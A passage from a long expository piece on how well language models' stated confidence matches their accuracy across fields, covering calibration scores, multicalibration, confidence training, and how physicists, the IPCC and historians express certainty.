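A model could seem overconfident in history just because the history questions were harder. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' confidence averaged 88%, but they answered 79% of the questions correctly. They were overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists found in people in the 1970s and call the hard-easy effect.

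The usual explanation is that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does. When questions get harder, accuracy drops more than confidence, which leads to overconfidence. When they get easier, confidence doesn't rise enough.

Existing tests vary in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached, and the model guesses the age at death. The model also gives the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real chance comes from official life tables. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the real chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the real chance was 92.0%.

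These averages show how a difference in difficulty could be mistaken for a difference between fields. Accuracy rose by 82 points from the hardest version to the easiest, but confidence rose by only 46. If the same straight-line relation held in other subjects, the models' confidence would be about 79% in a subject where they got 90% right and about 57% in one where they got 50% right. A tester would find the models underconfident by 11 points in the first subject and overconfident by 7 in the second, even though the subject itself had made no difference.

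Some models seem to have memorised the life tables. An automated judge found strong signs of this in 22% of the responses, but overconfidence still grew with difficulty in the responses with no such signs. The effect was much weaker in models that reason at length before they answer. For every 10-point rise in difficulty, overconfidence grew by about 7 points in ordinary chat models and by less than 2 in reasoning models.

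Results on 86 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, also suggest that overconfidence depends on difficulty. Seven of the 11 models got fewer than half of the puzzles right, and they were overconfident by between 26 and 55 points. The other four got more than 95% right. Three of those were overconfident by less than 5 points, and OpenAI's o3 was 15 points underconfident. All the models were given the same puzzles, so the subject alone can't explain these differences. Difficulty may not fully explain them either, because the better models may also have been better at judging their own answers.

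On SciQ, a set of school-level science questions, nearly all the models were underconfident. GPT-4o, for example, got 97% right with an average confidence of 92%. Results differ on harder science questions. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, tested up to 20 open models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. When they used the probability of the answer's letter as confidence, calibration error was higher on graduate-level science and multi-step arithmetic than on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge.

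To compare fields fairly, a tester would choose physics and history questions that the model gets right equally often, then see whether its confidence still differs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* for controlling for accuracy in this way when comparing models, and the same reasoning applies to fields. Each model needs its own matched set, because a question that is hard for one model may be easy for another.

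Difficulty explains less about discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the atlas, the applied group had the best AUROC and the lowest accuracy (83%), while the humanities had the highest accuracy (92%) and a middling AUROC. Within models, accuracy and AUROC were almost uncorrelated. So difficulty may largely explain why overconfidence differs between fields, but differences in discrimination need another explanation.

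Overconfident history answers mislead users whatever the cause, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every history answer, but gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. If the test has equal numbers of each, a correction for history as a whole would lower every figure to 70%. That would make the model more underconfident on the easy answers and leave it overconfident by 25 points on the hard ones.

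### Results that depend on the task

The penalty for confident errors also varies between tests. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a score based on decisions about when to answer. It awards points by the same rule as the tests that Kalai and colleagues propose, in which an error costs more as the threshold *t* for answering rises. Since different users would choose different thresholds, the score, called the Behavioral Alignment Score, averages over all values of *t* from 0 to 1. An answer given with confidence *s* then scores

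$$U(s) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A wrong answer at 60% confidence scores −0.32, and one at 99% scores −3.6, which cancels more than three correct answers at the same confidence. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected score is

$$s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$$

This is highest when *s* equals *p*, so a model can't gain by stating more or less confidence than it should.

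Wu and colleagues scored 12 models on SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions) and AIME (competition mathematics). Here are the results for two of OpenAI's models.

| Test | GPT-4o: accuracy | ECE | BAS | GPT-oss-120B: accuracy | ECE | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 21% | 0.705 | −1.30 | 12% | 0.585 | −0.66 |
| MedQA | 91% | 0.035 | 0.70 | 91% | 0.026 | 0.74 |
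| AIME | 12% | 0.738 | −5.06 | 75% | 0.072 | 0.57 |

All 12 models scored below zero on SimpleQA, so a user would have done better to ignore every answer. All 12 scored above zero on MedQA. Results on AIME varied by model, with GPT-4o doing badly and GPT-oss-120B doing well. MedQA and SimpleQA differ in format and difficulty as well as subject, so these scores don't show that models' confidence is more reliable in medicine than in general knowledge. MedQA offers four options to choose from, SimpleQA offers none, and SimpleQA was far harder for the models.

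Two results with the same ECE can carry different risks. On SimpleQA, Meta's Llama 3.3 and a mid-sized model from the French company Mistral had nearly identical ECEs of 0.681 and 0.688, but their BAS was −2.97 and −1.26. Llama 3.3 gave many more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%. Comparing fields by ECE alone could miss the same difference, which would matter to anyone who acts on a model's confident answers without checking them.

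How confidence is measured can change the result as much as the subject does. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions and compared several measures of confidence. In ordinary instruction-tuned models, stated confidence had no meaningful relation to whether the answer was right. Some reasoning models did better, especially OpenAI's open models. Agreement among ten repeated answers tracked accuracy well throughout. In the atlas, the frontier models' stated confidence did partly distinguish right from wrong answers in science, but those models were mostly larger and answered short multiple-choice questions.

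A tester who compares physics with history should use the same format and the same request for confidence in both. *Asking Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends that researchers report the format and the request, along with where the answer came from and what text preceded it.

### One correction or several

The simplest remedy is a single curve that converts stated confidence into corrected confidence. Wu and colleagues fitted such curves with isotonic regression, which uses answers already marked right or wrong to find the best-fitting curve that never falls as stated confidence rises.

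On SimpleQA, the correction reduced Llama 3.3's ECE from 0.681 to 0.015 and raised its BAS from −2.97 to 0.024. It removed the false confidence, but the corrected confidence figures were of little use because they didn't show which answers were right. Llama 3.3 got 19% of the questions right, and a program that gave every answer 19% confidence would have a BAS of about 0.02.

The correction needed few marked answers. Fifty were enough to cut GPT-oss-120B's expected calibration error from 0.642 to 0.063, about as low as with 1,000. With only ten, the error was still 0.239.

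But a curve that works for one test can fail on another. Llama 3.3's average confidence was similar on SimpleQA (about 87%, if it was overconfident throughout) and MedQA (between 80% and 88%), but its accuracy was 19% on SimpleQA and 84% on MedQA. A curve that uses only stated confidence therefore can't correct both. Fitting it to SimpleQA would make good medical answers look like guesses, while fitting it to MedQA would leave wrong SimpleQA answers looking reliable.

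The gain from separate corrections is smaller within a single test. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, estimated the chance that each answer from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was correct. They then compared different ways of correcting the estimates. These are the Brier scores on questions that they had kept aside for testing:

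| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One for the whole test | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By features of the model's reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On each of the four tests, one correction for the whole test achieved most of the improvement, and correcting by topic added the remaining 9% to 22%. Each test had its own overall correction, so these figures don't show how well a single correction would work across all four.

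More surprisingly, correcting by features of Qwen3-8B's written reasoning (fourth row) worked better than correcting by topic on three of the four tests. Fedorova and colleagues had another language model label the reasoning before each answer for these features, such as whether Qwen3-8B expressed doubt, revised a claim or checked a step.

Their computer-security questions show why. Among answers with a topic-corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which looks well calibrated. But only 50.0% were right when the model had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the other 53. The model was overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, and these errors cancelled within the topic, just as the errors in physics and history cancelled in the pooled score. The samples are small, and the experiment used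 a single small model whose reasoning the researchers could read. Still, the results suggest that a subject label is a fairly crude guide to when a model's confidence needs correcting.

### How multicalibration works

Fedorova and colleagues used multicalibration, a method that Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to make predictions about people fairer. The paper's example is a bank that assigns everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. The predictions could be right on average and still be unfair to those who were likely to repay. Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated, within a chosen tolerance, in each group on a list. The groups may overlap, so a question can belong to "history", "medicine" and "asks for a date" at once.

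A basic version of the method works like this:

1. Choose the groups and collect answers that someone has marked right or wrong.
2. For each group, take the answers at each level of confidence and compare that confidence with their accuracy.
3. Square each gap and multiply it by the share of all answers that it affects.
4. Find the largest result, and replace the confidence of those answers with their actual accuracy.
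5. Repeat until the remaining error in every group is within the tolerance.

Each correction lowers the Brier score by exactly the amount calculated in step 3. The score can't fall below zero, so the process has to end.

Suppose 40 of the 100 history questions in the physics and history example ask for a date. The model gets 36 of those right, or 90%, and 34 of the other 60, or about 57%. The tester uses three groups, physics, history and dates, so the date questions count in both the history and dates groups.

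| Correction | Answers affected | Old confidence | New confidence | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 100 | 80% | 90% | 0.005 |
| History | 100 | 80% | 70% | 0.005 |
| Dates | 40 | 70% | 90% | 0.008 |
| Rest of history | 60 | 70% | 57% | 0.005 |

After two corrections, history as a whole is calibrated, so a tester with only subject labels would stop there. But the model's confidence on dates is still 20 points too low. Raising it to 90% exposes the overconfidence in the rest of history, which the last correction removes. The final Brier score is about 0.137, compared with 0.150 for correction by subject alone. The model also becomes as confident about historical dates as about physics, which its accuracy on dates justifies.

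Historians might object that correct history answers now tend to get less confidence than correct physics answers, but this is fair if the model can't tell which of its history answers will be right. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues discuss a similar complaint about weather forecasts. A forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city 20%, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The mayor of the wetter city protests that its sunny days were just as sunny. But nobody could have picked out those days in advance, so the lower chance of sunshine was the right forecast. If the model can tell which history answers are more likely to be right, for example because it knows that dates are safer, the tester can add a group for them.

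Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the method can correct any existing predictor without making it less accurate overall. The cost is in marked answers. Their first, rough estimate of how many are enough grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^{6}\,\gamma^{6}}$$

where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of all the questions. They then improve on this estimate, but it shows where the cost lies. Adding more groups costs little. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the estimate by 64, and so does halving the tolerance.

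Measuring an accuracy of about 80% with a typical error of 5 percentage points takes 64 marked answers. Doing this for ten fields with five levels of confidence each would take 3,200, spread evenly across the 50 groups, and users' questions are rarely spread that evenly. A developer with a few hundred marked answers would do better to use a few large groups than a long list of disciplines.

The marked answers must also come from questions like those users will ask. Fedorova and colleagues warn that a correction fitted to trivia may fail on questions about politics. Multicalibration also can't correct a model's confidence in interpretive claims, because it needs answers marked right or wrong.

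### Whether training in one field helps in another

Developers can train the model to state better confidence figures instead of correcting them afterwards. If training in one field carried over to every other, developers would have less need to collect marked answers in each.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained two small models on school mathematics. They had each model answer every question ten times, then trained it to state the share of correct answers as its confidence. They trained only on that number, not on the model's reasoning or answers. Calibration also improved on tests the models hadn't been trained on. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.473 to 0.178 on harder mathematics and from 0.225 to 0.065 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Accuracy rose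 too, which by itself reduces overconfidence.

In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini on a wider mix of academic questions, school mathematics and trivia, then tested it in areas that the training had left out.

| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
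| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The training carried over better to new subjects than to a new way of expressing confidence. It helped in medicine and law, though the rise in AUROC for law could be chance. But a model trained to state a number for each answer was generally no better at saying which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training on the comparison didn't improve the numbers. Training on both together gave better results in medicine and law than training on numbers alone, with an ECE of 0.15 in each.

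*Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes tasks that depend on reasoning from tasks that depend on retrieving or copying information. It reports that confidence training carried over between tasks of the same kind, but training across the two kinds made both calibration and accuracy worse. Ordinary fine-tuning worked across both kinds once doubt about the reasoning was separated from doubt about where the evidence is.

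These findings conflict less than they seem to. Jang and colleagues moved from mathematics to science, but both tests required reasoning. Steyvers and colleagues trained their model on a mixture of reasoning and recall, so its training already covered more than one kind of doubt. Their trivia questions also came without accompanying text, so the model had to recall the answers. They may never have tested the transfer that failed in the 2026 paper.

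On this evidence, the difference between retrieval and reasoning matters more for training confidence than the difference between academic disciplines. Every field involves both kinds of task. A historian may ask a model to find a date in a letter, which is retrieval, or to work out from several letters who knew about a plan, which is reasoning. A programmer may ask what default value the documentation gives, or why a program crashes. A developer who trained confidence separately for history and software could miss the difference between retrieval and reasoning within each subject.

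Even within reasoning, confidence training can help more on some kinds of test than on others. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a stage of confidence training before reinforcement learning and checks whether models are more confident on the tests they do better on. With one reinforcement-learning method, the rank correlation between average confidence and accuracy rose from 0.619 to 0.976 across mathematical tests, but only from 0.548 to 0.643 across tests of general reasoning.

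Training can also improve calibration on average while making it worse on some kinds of questions. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, ECE averaged over the three new tests fell from 0.22 to 0.19, but it nearly doubled on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed this and released a model whose stated confidence had become less trustworthy on such questions.

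## Stating settled experimental facts

A model misleads its users if it states a preliminary result as fact or hedges a settled one, for example by saying that smoking "may" cause lung cancer. To avoid both mistakes, a developer needs to know how scientists decide that a result is settled.

### Replication and the five-sigma convention

Scientists rarely consider a question settled after one experiment. They wait for other groups to repeat it, preferably with different equipment, to guard against chance results and faults in a single laboratory. In 2012, two separate experiments, ATLAS and CMS, both found evidence for the Higgs boson.

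Particle physicists also have a numerical threshold, five sigma, for using the word "discovery". It is based on the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if nothing new exists. At five sigma, the p-value is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 3.5 million.

*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the threshold to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. Physicists were then searching for new particles by looking for bumps in graphs, and Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone would create about three false discoveries a year at four sigma (1 in 32,000) and one every 35 years at five sigma. Rosenfeld wrote that, for an experimenter, a smaller bump was "only a call for a repeat of the experiment".

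Searching in many places makes a chance bump in the data more likely, which physicists call the look-elsewhere effect. ATLAS found its Higgs signal at 5.9 sigma, but it had searched a wide range of possible masses. A chance bump of that size was about 100 times more likely somewhere in that range than at one particular mass, which reduced the significance to 5.1 sigma.

Five sigma doesn't mean that a discovery has only a 1 in 3.5 million chance of being false. That would confuse the probability of the data given a theory with the probability of the theory given the data. *Statistical Issues in Searches for New Physics* (2014) illustrates the difference with pregnancy: about 3% of women are pregnant, but far more than 3% of pregnant people are women. The probability that a new particle exists also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses*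 (2016) expresses this with Bayes' theorem:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid \text{data})}{P(H_0 \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{data} \mid H_0)} \times \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}$$

Here $H_1$ is the hypothesis that the particle exists, $H_0$ is the hypothesis that it doesn't, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are their probabilities before the experiment. Suppose a real particle would produce an excess of the required size half the time. The probability that it exists is then:

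| Before the experiment | After a three-sigma excess | After a five-sigma excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.7% | over 99.9999% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.004% | 15% |

Physicists already take a result's prior plausibility into account informally. Well before there was direct evidence, most would have bet that the Higgs boson existed, according to *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013). Grosso and colleagues write that physicists often accept three sigma as evidence for a process that established theory predicts.

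The table's figures also hold only if the experimenters understood their equipment. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported, with a significance of about six sigma, that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. The cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable. So a model that finds "five sigma" in a paper shouldn't tell its user that there is a 99.99997% chance the particle exists.

Few other sciences have a threshold like this. One alternative is to ask scientists whether they agree, but the answer depends on how the question is worded. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* describes a survey in which only 78% of respondents in Argentina agreed that a virus causes Covid-19. The researchers suspected that the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" had lowered agreement, especially as the invitation had come from a philosopher. They then asked Argentine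 scientists whether scientific evidence shows that a virus causes the disease, and 142 of 143 agreed.

### The two IPCC scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has to describe findings with very different kinds of support. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out two scales for doing so. The likelihood scale gives words for probabilities:

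| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's other scale, which it calls "confidence", has five levels, from very low to very high. It describes how good the evidence for a finding is and how far experts agree, which is not what calibration tests measure. Under the guidance, authors should not treat it as a probability, although the IPCC's previous assessment had defined "very high confidence" as at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct.

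The scales can differ, as in the fifth assessment's estimate of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The report called warming of 1.5 to 4.5 °C "likely", with high confidence, and warming above 6 °C "very unlikely", with medium confidence. The second probability is closer to certainty, but the grounds for it are weaker. Someone can also have excellent grounds for giving a coin a 50% chance of landing heads.

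If a model gives "50%" both for a coin toss and for a question it has no information about, the user can't tell the two cases apart from the number. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. A calibration test checks only the probability, but a user may also want to know how easily new research could change it.

IPCC authors have found the scales hard to apply. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood reports criticism that they used the scales inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. A developer who borrowed the scales would need to define them for users and avoid using "confidence" in both senses.

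### The case for plain assertion

When the evidence is overwhelming, the IPCC guidance allows authors to state a finding as fact, with no qualifier. The main reason for a model to do the same is that a needless hedge is inaccurate. On the IPCC scale, "smoking is likely to cause lung cancer" means there could be up to a one in three chance that it doesn't. Hedging everything also makes a model's hedges useless, because users can't tell which ones reflect real doubt.

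The right wording depends on how much research supports the claim. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), some participants found "might" too vague, and many preferred "the study suggests". One participant explained that a single study of a single population deserves less weight than a synthesis of the evidence. By the same reasoning, "a study suggests that smoking causes lung cancer" would misleadingly imply that the claim depends on one study.

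A model can also mislead by giving a rejected view equal space, which critics of journalism call false balance. *A dangerous balancing act* quotes the science writer Boyce Rensberger, who said balanced coverage means "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence". *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, identifies false balance in coverage of the US president's September 2025 warnings about the drug, where some reports presented the warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

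Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested the effect of false balance on 714 Americans. Four groups read a mock news article in which some scientists presented evidence that humans are warming the climate and others rejected it. Three of these groups first read a description of studies finding 97% agreement among scientists, an explanation of how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate, or both. A control group didn't see the article. Everyone then estimated how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming.

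| What participants read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% |
| Article only | 63.5% |
| 97% figure, then article | 86.1% |
| Explanation of fake debate, then article | 70.0% |
| Both messages, then article | 83.9% |

The article alone lowered estimates by 5.4 points, a difference that was only just statistically significant (*p* = .046). It had no significant effect on whether participants accepted that humans are warming the climate, or on their support for climate policies. The 97% figure had a much larger effect, but no group read it without the article, so the experiment can't show whether the article still lowered estimates among participants who read both.

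Koehler (2016) provides evidence on that point in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*. All participants saw exactly how many experts on a panel took each side. Some also read one comment from each side, and knew how Koehler had chosen the comments. Those participants distinguished less clearly between issues where the experts largely agreed and issues where they were divided. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

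A model that presents two opposing arguments may leave users thinking the question is unsettled, even if it adds that 97% of experts accept one of them. It would do better to state the finding and the evidence for it. If the user asks about the rejected view, the model can explain why scientists reject it.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that none of three language models shifted towards false balance when users expressed scepticism about science. One of them, a Llama model, asserted the consensus nearly three times as often, by the study's measure. But a user's scepticism doesn't change the evidence, so it shouldn't make a model sound more or less certain.

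Developers also need to catch the opposite fault, which is stating claims that are still in dispute as if they were settled. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes an automated audit for this, but it flags only replies that contain no hedging words. It would miss an overconfident main claim if the reply said "perhaps" about a side issue.

### The field's certainty and the model's recall

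One argument for caution is that scientists have sometimes been wrong about facts they considered settled. For over thirty years, textbooks said that human cells have 48 chromosomes. The zoologist Theophilus Painter had reported that number in 1923, and other researchers repeated the count and agreed. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan used better methods and found 46.

Cases like this are a reason to stop short of absolute certainty, but not to hedge every fact. Suppose one settled fact in a thousand will eventually turn out to be false. If a model can't tell which one, it should be 99.9% confident in each, and saying "probably" would badly understate that confidence.

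A stronger reason for caution is that the model may misremember what scientists have established. The speed of light is exactly 299,792,458 metres per second, because the definition of the metre fixes that number. Physicists have no doubt about the figure, but a model could still get a digit wrong. If a misremembered answer is always wrong, then

$$P(\text{answer correct}) = P(\text{model recalls the accepted answer}) \times P(\text{accepted answer is true, given that recall})$$

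Suppose physicists have measured the half-life of a rare isotope so well that the accepted figure is 99.9% certain, but a model has only an 80% chance of recalling it correctly. The model's confidence in its answer should be about 80%, and nearly all of the doubt is about whether it recalled the figure correctly.

The wording should make clear whether the doubt is about the measurement or the model's memory of it. "Scientists think the half-life is about 12 days" wrongly suggests that the measurement is uncertain. If the model instead writes "Physicists have measured this precisely, but I may have the figure wrong", the user knows to look it up. With the gravitational constant, a model can remember the recommended value perfectly, but looking it up won't remove the doubt because laboratories still disagree about the later digits.

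Frontier models now recall a great deal of specialist physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web search and 46 without it, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Many of the problems depend on formulas from research papers, so the models must have memorised much of the literature. The physicists ran each test only once, so small differences in score may be due to chance.

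Without web search, Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible to solve, but it solved both with search. A user could have mistaken the model's failure for a fact about physics, which is why the source of doubt matters. Searching can also introduce errors. With web search, Opus used the starting data from a related paper instead of the data in the question, a mistake it didn't make without search.

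It is difficult to measure how well a model remembers a fact. Müller and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions often makes them put nearly all their probability on one multiple-choice answer. A probability close to 100% may therefore be a side effect of training, which makes it poor evidence of good recall. For doubtful facts, the developer can have the model consult a reliable table before it answers.

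### Errors in answer keys

A test can also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident if its answer key is wrong. Suppose a model is right on 99% of questions, but 5% of the keys are wrong. If the faulty keys are spread evenly, the model's measured accuracy will be

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)\,e\,m$$

where *a* is its true accuracy, *e* is the share of wrong keys, and *m* is the chance that a wrong answer happens to match a wrong key. The first term is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, and the second can't exceed 0.0005. So the model scores about 94%, and its justified 99% confidence looks 5 points too high. A developer who trained it to match the key would make it underconfident.

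Faulty keys distort measures of discrimination even more. Suppose the same model gives all its correct answers one high level of confidence and its few errors a lower one, for a perfect AUROC of 1. If 5% of the keys are wrong, about five in six of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and the model gave them high confidence. The measured AUROC falls to about 0.58, not far above chance. Faulty keys could have contributed to the low discrimination scores for natural science in the Metacognitive Profile Atlas.

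Expert audits suggest that faulty marking is common in difficult physics tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review six benchmarks. They identified 308 apparent errors by models:

| Source of the apparent error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed question or reference solution | 194 | 63% |
| Correct answer marked wrong | 95 | 31% |
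| Genuine model error | 19 | 6% |

In one case, an automated grader gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the answer key had the equivalent $\sqrt{6}P/18$. Another question asked for an energy without specifying which of two conventions to use, and the two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four.

These shares cover only answers marked wrong, so they don't mean that 63% of all the questions were flawed. Of the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, the auditors reviewed 98 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently missed. They found flaws in 86 of them, so at least 43% of the physics questions were flawed. The model scored 47.3% on the original set and 78.7% after the flawed questions were removed. Ansari and colleagues also cite an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry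 and biology answers were probably wrong.

Experts can make mistakes even on problems they wrote themselves. In TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong than in the final count. When the experts checked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right in every such case. Each correction raised Astra's score by 2 percentage points.

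Checking only the questions where the model and the answer key disagree would miss cases where both are wrong in the same way. Some of the physicists who contributed problems had used AI tools to help solve them, which makes shared mistakes more likely. A tester should therefore also check a random sample of questions, including some where the model's answer matched the key.

The tester can use that sample to estimate the share of wrong keys and correct the score. In the first example, dividing 94.05% by 0.95 gives the model's true accuracy of 99%. To compare fields, the tester needs a separate estimate for each. If 5% of the physics keys and 1% of the history keys were wrong, a model that was 99% accurate in both would score 94% in physics and 98% in history. If it expressed 99% confidence in both, it would look more overconfident in physics only because more of the physics keys were wrong.

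## How historians state what is certain and what is disputed

Historians work from what an event left behind, such as letters, official records, objects and memories, because they can't repeat the event the way a second laboratory can repeat an experiment. Some of their conclusions are as secure as any measured constant, while others stay in dispute for generations. Research on the outbreak of the First World War has produced many conclusions of both kinds.

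### From sources to claims

A source's provenance is who made it, when, and whether anyone has altered it since. In December 1914 the French government published the Yellow Book, a collection of diplomatic documents that put its conduct in a good light. In one telegram, the French ambassador in St Petersburg appeared to report that Russia had ordered general mobilisation, calling up its whole army, because Austria-Hungary had already done so. His original telegram gave no reason. Officials had added this one, which was false because Russia had mobilised first. Historians can still use the published version, but only as evidence of what the French government wanted people to believe.

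Historians sometimes investigate a source's origins and remain unsure. Kurt Riezler, an adviser to the German chancellor, left a diary that seems to record the chancellor's thinking in July 1914. The entries for those weeks are on loose sheets, unlike the later ones, and historians have argued since the 1980s about whether Riezler rewrote them after the war. Anyone who relies on these entries should mention the dispute.

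Historians also ask how the information reached the writer. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker applies this kind of reasoning to intelligence work in *From Unreliable Sources*, where he defines a source's reliability as the share of the original information that it preserves. Reliabilities multiply along a chain of sources, so if a courtier repeats with 90% reliability a rumour that was 50% reliable when it reached him, his account is 45% reliable.

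A second source adds support only if it is independent of the first. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of having happened, and a report of it is three times as likely if it happened than if it didn't. One report raises the probability of the event to 75%, and a second, independent report raises it to 90%. If the second writer only copied the first, the probability stays at 75%.

Tucker counts witnesses as independent when no information about the event has passed between them, even if one prompted another to speak. For example, an investigator may tell people who have sworn to keep a secret that one of them has talked, without revealing what that person said. This gives the others a reason to talk, but they must supply the details themselves.

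Agreement among witnesses is also weaker evidence when they share a motive. Tucker's example is the Iraqi exiles who told Western governments before 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They wanted an invasion, so they would probably have said this whether or not it was true. Statesmen from every country wrote memoirs after 1918 saying that their own government had wanted peace, and this proves little for the same reason. An admission that damages the writer's own side is better evidence.

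Silence in the record can count as evidence too. It counts most when the people who kept the records would have known about the event, thought it worth recording and meant their account to be complete. Suppose *r* is the chance that an event would have left a record that historians would have found by now. If they have found none, then

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times (1 - r)$$

At *r* = 0.95, silence cuts the odds to a twentieth. At *r* = 0.1, it hardly changes them.

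In *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism*, Tucker gives an example of missing records that count as evidence against a claim. A Czech conspiracy theory from 1991 held that the secret police had run the dissident movement Charter 77, and that the two sides had agreed to share power after communism. Comparable deals in Latin America and South Africa left documents and legal guarantees, but nobody has found any trace of a Czech one. Historians also lack a full record of the talks between the French president and the Tsar in St Petersburg from 20 to 23 July 1914, but leaders often talk privately without taking minutes, so this gap is weak evidence about whether they discussed going to war.

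### Two accounts of the reasoning

On 5 July 1914 the Austro-Hungarian ambassador in Berlin telegraphed Vienna that the Kaiser had promised full support against Serbia. The next day the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, repeated the promise in a telegram to the German ambassador in Vienna. Historians call this promise the "blank cheque" and treat it as a fact. Philosophers have given two main accounts of what entitles historians to do so.

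C. Behan McCullagh's account is inference to the best explanation. In *Justifying Historical Descriptions* (1984), he set out seven conditions for accepting a hypothesis about the past:

1. Together with what historians already accept, it implies evidence that they can observe.
2. It explains a greater variety of evidence than its rivals do.
3. It makes that evidence more probable.
4. It is more plausible, given what historians already know.
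5. It needs fewer new assumptions.
6. It conflicts with fewer accepted beliefs.
7. It beats its rivals by so much that further research is unlikely to reverse the result.

A rival explanation of the first telegram is that the ambassador, who was in his seventies, misunderstood or exaggerated. But the chancellor's telegram would then need a separate mistake to explain it. The promise explains both telegrams, and also why Austro-Hungarian ministers discussed war so confidently on 7 July. McCullagh's seventh condition matters most for wording, because a hypothesis only slightly ahead of its rivals may be the best explanation available, but a historian who stated it as fact would be overconfident.

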